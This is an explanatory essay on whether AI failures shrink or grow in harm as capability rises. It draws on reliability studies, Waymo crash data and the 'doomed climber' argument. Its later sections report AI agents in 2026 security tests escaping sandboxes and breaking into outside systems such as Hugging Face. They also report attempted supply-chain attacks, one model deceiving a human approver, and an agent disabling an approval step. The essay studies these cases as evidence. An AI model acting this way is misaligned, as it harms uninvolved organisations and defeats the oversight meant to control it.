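Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They ask whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

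The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on programming problems, multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about how an AI should behave, usually with at least 30 sampled answers to each. The multiple-choice results use a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held within single questions. When Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at one question into a longer half and a shorter half, accuracy was about the same in both, but the errors in the longer half were noticeably more scattered.

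Instructing models to reason longer, by contrast, improved their scores and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence. So extra thinking probably isn't harmful in itself, and an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

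The study is about what kind of failures remain, and it doesn't show that bigger models fail more. For example, if bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.3 to 0.2, error drops from 0.9 to 0.4 even though the share from variance rises from a third to a half.

That still affects the error ratio, because scattered errors are easier to remove. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. Like von Neumann's voting scheme, averaging can't remove errors that the copies share. It also works better for answers than for actions, because actions such as bank transfers can't be averaged.

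Scattered errors are compatible with METR's unanimous runs, because METR records only success or failure. If an agent fails a task five times in five different ways, METR counts its runs as unanimous even though Hägele and colleagues would call them incoherent.

The study provides little evidence about badly chosen goals, because every task it used to measure bias had a well-defined right answer. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors disappear.

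### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and concluded that two years of rapid progress had brought only small improvements in reliability. How strongly this suggests that failures don't fall as models improve depends on what they mean by reliability.

One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, it scores

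(2p − 1)²

Each agent attempted each task five times. An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. So if a new model succeeds four times at a task its predecessor always failed, failures drop by 80 percent and consistency drops from 1 to 0.36.

That is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability independently of accuracy. Some of their other measures also compare a model with itself. Robustness to wording, for example, is the model's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals. Scores on such measures can stay flat while failures per attempt fall steeply. Flat scores show that the remaining failures are still hard to foresee, which matters to a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work.

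Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, but barely changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant with web access. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks may offer more ways to fail, though they mention other possible causes. Most models performed well even when tools failed with a probability of 20 percent, but many did worse when an instruction was merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

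Rule violations on τ-bench are the measure closest to a count of harmful errors, and the newest models committed them much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

Errors in the tests also limit what anyone can measure. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and accuracy rose for all the models. Such errors matter more as a model improves. Suppose 2 percent of answer keys are wrong and a model's true failure rate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent. The measured rate falls from about 6 percent to about 3 percent, so failures seem to have halved when they actually fell by three quarters.

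### Wrong answers in place of no answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known source for the claim that progress makes AI less reliable. It compared older and newer models from several families. Early models often avoided a question, while later ones, which were larger and had more training with human feedback, were more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer.

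Whether that means more failures depends on how we count refusals. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 40, while a new one answers 65 correctly, gets 30 wrong and avoids 5. If avoided questions count as error cases, errors fell from 60 to 35. If only wrong answers count, errors rose from 20 to 30, a growth exponent of about 0.84. The definition used so far counts a refusal caused by incapacity as an error case, but such a refusal usually does little harm, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

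Zhou and colleagues also found no range of easy questions in which either the models made no errors or people reliably noticed them. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that user supervision isn't the solution because people trust the models too much. The computer scientist Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the larger models tended to be better at difficult tasks.

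The models in the study are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models. They describe these as anecdotes, which can show that a weakness persists but not how common it is.

The Princeton tests provide better evidence on newer models because they recorded how confident each agent said it was in its work. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to be more confident about successes than about failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An assistant that always claims to be 80 percent sure and is right 80 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its users know how many mistakes to expect but not where to look for them. The difficulty that Zhou and colleagues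 described is therefore smaller but still present.

### 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis are a rare case in which a system's failures were counted in a consistent unit, per mile, as it took on more varied conditions. The figures for June 2024 come from The Verge Today and those for March 2026 from Waymo.

| Millions of driverless miles | By June 2024 | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 15.4 | 80.6 |
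| San Francisco area | 5.9 | 67.1 |
| Los Angeles | 0.9 | 51.8 |
| Austin | 0.01 | 15.8 |
| Atlanta | – | 5.4 |
| **Total** | 22.2 | 220.6 |

Phoenix's share of the total fell from 69 to 37 percent. Waymo also added airports, EVwire reports. If each new kind of setting brought failures faster than it brought useful trips, the crash rate should have risen relative to that of human drivers in the same places.

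Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers barely changed between 170 million and 220 million miles. At 170 million, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, 83 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. At 220 million, the figures were 94, 82 and 82 percent. The change in serious crashes is too small to mean much. The 94 percent figure corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had 50. One more crash would have brought it back to 92 percent.

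Those percentages compare Waymo with human drivers, but to estimate the growth exponent we need Waymo's own crash counts. TechYes (2023) reported three crashes with injuries in the first 7.1 million miles, or 0.42 per million. Waymo (2026) estimated that it had prevented 841 injury crashes over 270 million miles by September 2026. If its injury crash rate was still 82 percent below that of human drivers, it had about 185 such crashes, or 0.68 per million miles. Miles grew by a factor of 38 and crashes by a factor of 62, which gives an exponent of 1.13.

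The figures are consistent with crashes growing in proportion to miles, at a rate far below that of human drivers. They are not good evidence that crashes grew faster than miles, because three crashes are a tiny sample. With five, the exponent relating crashes to miles would have been 0.99. The human benchmark also rose, from 2.78 injury crashes per million miles to about 3.8, so either the newer areas are more dangerous or the two analyses count injuries differently.

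Measured crash rates depend a lot on what counts as a crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an older count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars from several companies and judged only 22 percent serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that serious in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. Waymo (2023) had counted two in its first million miles, too few to establish a trend.

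Waymo publishes most of these figures itself, and Hawkins, a transportation journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider them incomplete. The human benchmarks Waymo uses are for surface streets. Crash rates also leave out most of the ways a taxi can fail, such as blocking an ambulance or getting stuck in a construction zone.

Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and reviews their safety before deploying them. It expands into a new setting only once the failure rate there is very low, far below the 50% that METR uses to mark the edge of a system's ability. The steady crash rate is therefore partly due to this policy, and a company that opened new cities sooner might have a very different record with the same cars.

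### Incidents without attempts

For most AI systems, the only public record of failures is a collection of incident reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts these reports by kind of risk. The share classified as a lack of capability or robustness has fallen since 2021.

The share of incidents caused by systems that weren't good enough for the job would fall if AI systems made fewer mistakes for each thing they do, but it would also fall if other incidents became more common. Suppose a database has 100 incidents from one year, 40 of them with that cause, and 400 from a later year, 100 of them with that cause. The share has fallen from 40 percent to 25 percent, although the number of such incidents is two and a half times as high. A wave of fraud with cloned voices could produce the other 300. Most of those would be successes for the software, because it did what its users wanted.

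Like Yampolskiy's list of failures, such a database doesn't record how often people used AI, so it can't be used to tell whether incidents per use rose or fell. Incidents caused by incapacity fell by three quarters per use if use grew tenfold between those two years, but rose by a quarter if use only doubled.

Incident counts are also skewed because journalists report what is new or alarming. A wrong refund rarely gets into a database, while the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, was widely reported. Reporting habits also change over time. A chatbot's invented citation made the news when few people had seen one, but once such cases are common, a new one may go unrecorded even if it does just as much damage.

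US rules require operators of self-driving cars to report every crash, and Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. Developers of AI assistants could make a similar calculation possible by publishing, from their logs, how many payments, file changes and messages their agents attempt each month and how many of those actions users reverse. Counting reversals would miss mistakes that nobody notices, but dividing them by the number of attempts would give a rate.

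## Whether each failure does more harm

Even if we counted reversed actions per attempt, a five-dollar refund and an attack on another company would each count as one failure, so we also need to know how severe each failure is. If an office assistant's failure rate halves while its average failure becomes ten times as harmful, expected harm rises fivefold.

The growth exponent can cover severity too. Suppose average severity grows in proportion to S^b, where S is the number of successes. Since the number of failures is E = c·S^a, total harm grows as S^(a+b) and harm per success as S^(a+b−1). If a and b are both 0.5, a hundredfold increase in successes brings ten times as many failures, which are on average ten times as harmful. Total harm rises a hundredfold, so harm per success stays the same even though the error ratio falls by 90%. Yampolskiy predicts that failures will become both more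 frequent and more serious, but AI could become more dangerous even if they only became more serious.

### One failure in 3,906

An average can also depend on a single event. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a year, and failures are five times rarer for each tenfold increase in harm.

| Harm per failure (dollars) | Failures per year | Total harm (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,125 | 31,250 |
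| 100 | 625 | 62,500 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

One failure out of 3,906 causes 51 percent of the harm. Distributions like this, in which extreme values become rare only slowly, are called heavy-tailed. The chance that a failure does more harm than x falls roughly as x^(−α). Here α is about 0.7, because failures become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in harm, and 10^0.7 is about 5. If they became twenty times rarer instead, α would be about 1.3, and the ten-dollar failures would cause 51 percent of the harm. When α is 1 or less, the average harm is finite only if something limits the worst case, so expected harm depends mainly on that limit.

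Now suppose the company gives the assistant control of larger accounts, which adds a ten-million-dollar failure about once every five years. Expected annual harm doubles from about 2 million dollars to about 4 million, while the number of failures rises by 0.005 percent. In roughly four years out of five, no such failure happens and the company's records look the same as before.

These figures are imaginary, and incident databases can't supply real ones, because they leave out most mild failures. (A long tail of rare kinds of failure is a different problem, since all of those failures could be mild.)

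### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that rising severity can even make safety work dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk would only make her fall from a greater height, so a bystander who cares about her should refuse to give it to her.

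Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we expect AI to have at its first failure, because they postpone that failure while AI keeps improving.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

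The argument concludes that we shouldn't make AI safer. Its premises concern expected outcomes, so exceptions such as a high fall that ends on a pillow don't refute them. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, because anyone who dislikes the conclusion must reject a premise. They don't oppose safety measures in general, since some, such as sterilizing a scalpel, don't lead to more dangerous tools.

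### Does the first failure end the climb?

The argument compares actions by their first failure, but what happens afterwards matters just as much. Suppose AI becomes more powerful for five years, and the harm a failure would do rises tenfold each year, from 10 units in the first year to 100,000 in the fifth. A safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50 percent to 20 percent.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected harm if development ends at the first failure | Expected harm if development continues regardless |
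|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,905 | 55,555 |
| 20% | 9,362 | 22,222 |

If the first failure ends development, the safety measure more than doubles the expected harm, even though it raises the chance of avoiding failure altogether from 3 percent to 33 percent. The argument therefore doesn't depend on failure being certain. If development continues after a failure, the same measure cuts expected harm by 60 percent, because it prevents small failures without making AI more powerful.

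Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be much worse, but we should obviously save it anyway. They agree, but answer that nobody can be sure that an AI catastrophe is inevitable. Losing the village might also lead the town to protect itself. And if AI seems safe, it may attract more money, which would bring the catastrophe sooner. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated in such cases.

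Cappelen and colleagues call replies of this type holism, because they look beyond the first failure, and they consider two others. The first is that a serious first failure might teach people more than a mild one. They respond that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. But that doesn't follow, because a lesson from one fall can change the next climb. The second is that a bad enough first failure would end all climbing, and they admit that they have no decisive answer to it.

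The other reply is that AI's benefits might outweigh even a catastrophe. They consider this too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

### Outrunning the danger

An optimist can reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. This sets a high bar. If development ends at the first failure in the five-year example, the safety measure has to cut the yearly risk from 50 percent to about 4 percent before it reduces expected harm at all. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve so quickly:

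- Every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can be.
- Each step towards perfection is harder than the last, as in hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision.
- Even if AI helps safety keep pace with danger, a brief lapse is enough for disaster, and a lapse does more damage the later it comes.

Extra reliability isn't always so expensive, as von Neumann's bundles of wires showed for parts that fail independently.

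Even if failure is inevitable, people can still try to reduce the harm it does. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug before an AI system spreads a virus, but they doubt that mitigation can contain a final catastrophe. Harm can be easy to cause and very hard to cancel, like ripples in a pond, and deaths can't be reversed. Mitigation might also make some failures happen earlier and others later. If severity rises steeply with time, delaying some failures would add more harm than hastening others would prevent.

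They allow one important exception, for aids that can also make failures less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so a fall from higher up might hurt less. An undo function or a spending limit on an AI system is more like a handle than chalk. A company may give its assistant more work because of the limit, but the limit also reduces the damage when something goes wrong.

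### Four things that make a failure worse

A simple formula for the harm of one failure is

harm = n × d × t × (1 − u)

where n is the number of connected systems that the failure reaches, d is the damage to each per hour, t is the number of hours before someone stops it, and u is the share of the damage that people can undo. These correspond to coupling, the energy or power available, the time to intervene, and reversibility.

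Suppose the assistant sends 4,000 dollars an hour to the wrong account. Someone stops it after three hours, and the company recovers three quarters of the money, so the loss is 3,000 dollars. If the same mistake spreads through a shared supplier list to five offices, each losing 4,000 dollars an hour for 12 hours, and the company recovers only a quarter of the money, the loss is 180,000 dollars. That loss is 60 times as large, even though the assistant is no more capable.

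Coupling is central to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain, he argued that any system with tightly coupled parts and complex interactions will eventually have an accident that its operators don't understand. Breaking an organization into independent units loosens the coupling but makes the whole more complex.

High reliability theory studies organizations that nevertheless go for long periods without major accidents. Shrivastava and colleagues, whom Williams and Yampolskiy cite, reconcile the two theories by arguing that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it would take far longer to happen than the system will last. Similarly, a fall that is certain within 10,000 years is no reason to refuse the climber chalk today.

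The power available to a system limits the damage it can do, however often it fails. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that AI could do harm only with the power people put directly under its control. They give autonomous weapons as an example of how failures can become more severe without being of a new kind, because a machine designed to kill is especially dangerous when it malfunctions. Giving a system another tool can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the tool lets it do more.

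How soon people intervene depends on how quickly they notice and understand a problem. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. A good safety record can also delay intervention. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how people become complacent, depart from written procedures and are then unprepared for an emergency. A falling failure rate could therefore make the remaining failures worse.

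Engineers can also design systems to leave time to respond to a failure. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, after which new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making an AI system's actions reversible, which raises u.

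### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

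Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. Anthropic now counts four incidents. In each, testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs, which contained three incidents, and later about 481 million transcripts, which contained four. That is one incident in 47,000 runs and one in 120 million transcripts. Neither figure is a good estimate of the failure rate, because only about 2 percent of the transcripts in the larger search showed possible signs of internet access. Any such rate would look tiny, even though each incident involved a real organization that had not agreed to be involved.

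The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in the same month. In a security test that ran 122 times, some agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* gives these counts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

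Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5, so they are not 19 independent failures. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's staff ended the runs within an hour of an alert on July 28, but the behavior had begun on July 25, so the agents had up to three days to act. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and it had deliberately allowed internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

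All of these tests were unusual. AISI and Anthropic ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and AISI warns it can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. Problems have continued since July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened files that weren't public.

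### Fewer failures and worse ones

AISI then built simulated versions of the problem, in which an agent given a difficult security challenge can attack unrelated software projects. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, without its cyber safeguards, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that no person had written the reply. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that once AISI spelled out what was off limits, Astra took out-of-scope actions in 4 of 49 samples from some of the scenarios, down from 26. AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

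OpenAI, however, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and Sol received 73.

Both findings can be true, and together they show how harm can rise while failures fall. Suppose people give each model 99,900 ordinary tasks and 100 security challenges like AISI's, and the models misbehave at the rates measured in these tests.

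| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flags on ordinary tasks | 135 | 63 |
| Attacks during security challenges | 6.3 | 29.2 |
| All failures | 141 | 92 |
| Harm, if an attack counts as ten flags | 198 | 355 |

Failures drop by about a third while harm rises by about 80 percent. Harm rises whenever an attack is more than about three times as bad as a flagged case. But the mix of tasks is invented, and the attack rates come from models without their usual safeguards, so the table doesn't show that Astra is more harmful in practice.

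Some of these failures didn't require a model as strong as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed the simulated attacks, but less often. GPT-5.5 completed none, but the AI Security Institute had earlier ranked it among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, so the reason may be greater restraint rather than a lack of skill. Some of Astra's flagged cases, such as turning off the approval step before scheduling an automated job, need little skill. Replit's assistant deleted a database long before any of these models existed.

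Much weaker models, such as those that struggled with beginner-level cyber tasks in 2024, probably couldn't have caused July's most serious failures. Anthropic's incidents happened in sessions with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 had to keep up a deception over many steps.

There is clearer evidence about taking over a well-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra took control of its target in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These were successes, since AISI had asked for the attack. But if an Astra model did the same thing without being asked, it would be a failure that Sol could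 not have produced under those conditions. (The conditions were favorable. The network had no security team, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start.)

OpenAI names both unauthorized action by the model and misuse by criminals as ways Astra could cause severe harm.

### Will there be warnings?

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that people will have many chances to learn from AI failures. He is responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who see the greatest difficulty in the gap between AI that can't yet destroy humanity and AI that can. Barak expects capabilities to grow continuously, with no sharp line between the two. If methods for controlling AI are inadequate, he expects increasingly large accidents long before one that could kill everyone. He also expects people to have better AI to help with defense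 and research.

Barak doesn't promise that the worst likely failure will shrink at least as fast as capability grows, though one critic read him that way. He accepts that safety methods might improve too slowly, in which case he would expect the harm from AI to grow exponentially. But he thinks dangerous tendencies, such as secretly pursuing other goals, could be reduced to zero. If researchers managed that, a powerful system's worst likely failure could be milder than a weak system's, because the powerful system would be very unlikely to attempt the great harm it could do.

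Other readers doubted that early warnings would be enough. One replied that even gradual progress has to cross from failures people can learn from to one that kills them. Another imagined that AI systems can reliably hide their intentions once they reach some level of capability, but need to be much more capable to take over the world. Researchers could then study only the systems that hide their intentions badly, which might differ in important ways from the rest.

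Barak finds it unlikely that a series of models would hide their goals perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations, so people can observe it.

The incidents of 2026 are the sort of warning that Barak predicted. They were serious and visible, and they led AISI to tighten its controls on internet access and start building live monitoring. Development continued. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI had tested a successor by December. This weakens the argument from the doomed climber, which is strongest when an early failure stops the climb, although none of these failures came close to causing 10,000 deaths. But the warnings come only from failures that people caught, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)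 acknowledges that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

### Power that people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing, but they distinguish capability from power. A system can cause a catastrophe only if it has enough power, and they think people can control how much it gets. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down. They expect organizations to let a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones.

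They would therefore give each system only the access its task requires, and use automatic shutoffs and outside monitoring to limit the damage from mistakes. If people held systems' power constant as capability grew, severity might not grow at all, in which case b would be zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to punish careless companies. They note that Waymo, which has a strong safety record, outlasted the more aggressive driverless car programs of Uber and Cruise. They concede that market pressure worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They also expect that companies will be tempted to automate larger tasks from start to finish, which would make mistakes harder to see and correct.

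AISI's incident partly supports them. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided open internet access and removed the safeguards. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. With less access, the same models could have done less. But AISI's experience also shows how power can grow without anyone deciding to grant more. The same internet connection let a stronger model do more, and the permission stayed in place after the reason for it no longer applied.

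The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because the agents broke out of their test and used access nobody had meant to give them. In AISI's simulated network, the Astra models also started without login credentials and gained control of their target. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first. But limits on access protect people only if the system can't get around them. A company's 500-dollar limit on its assistant's payments, for example, caps the harm of a wrong payment unless the assistant can change the limit.
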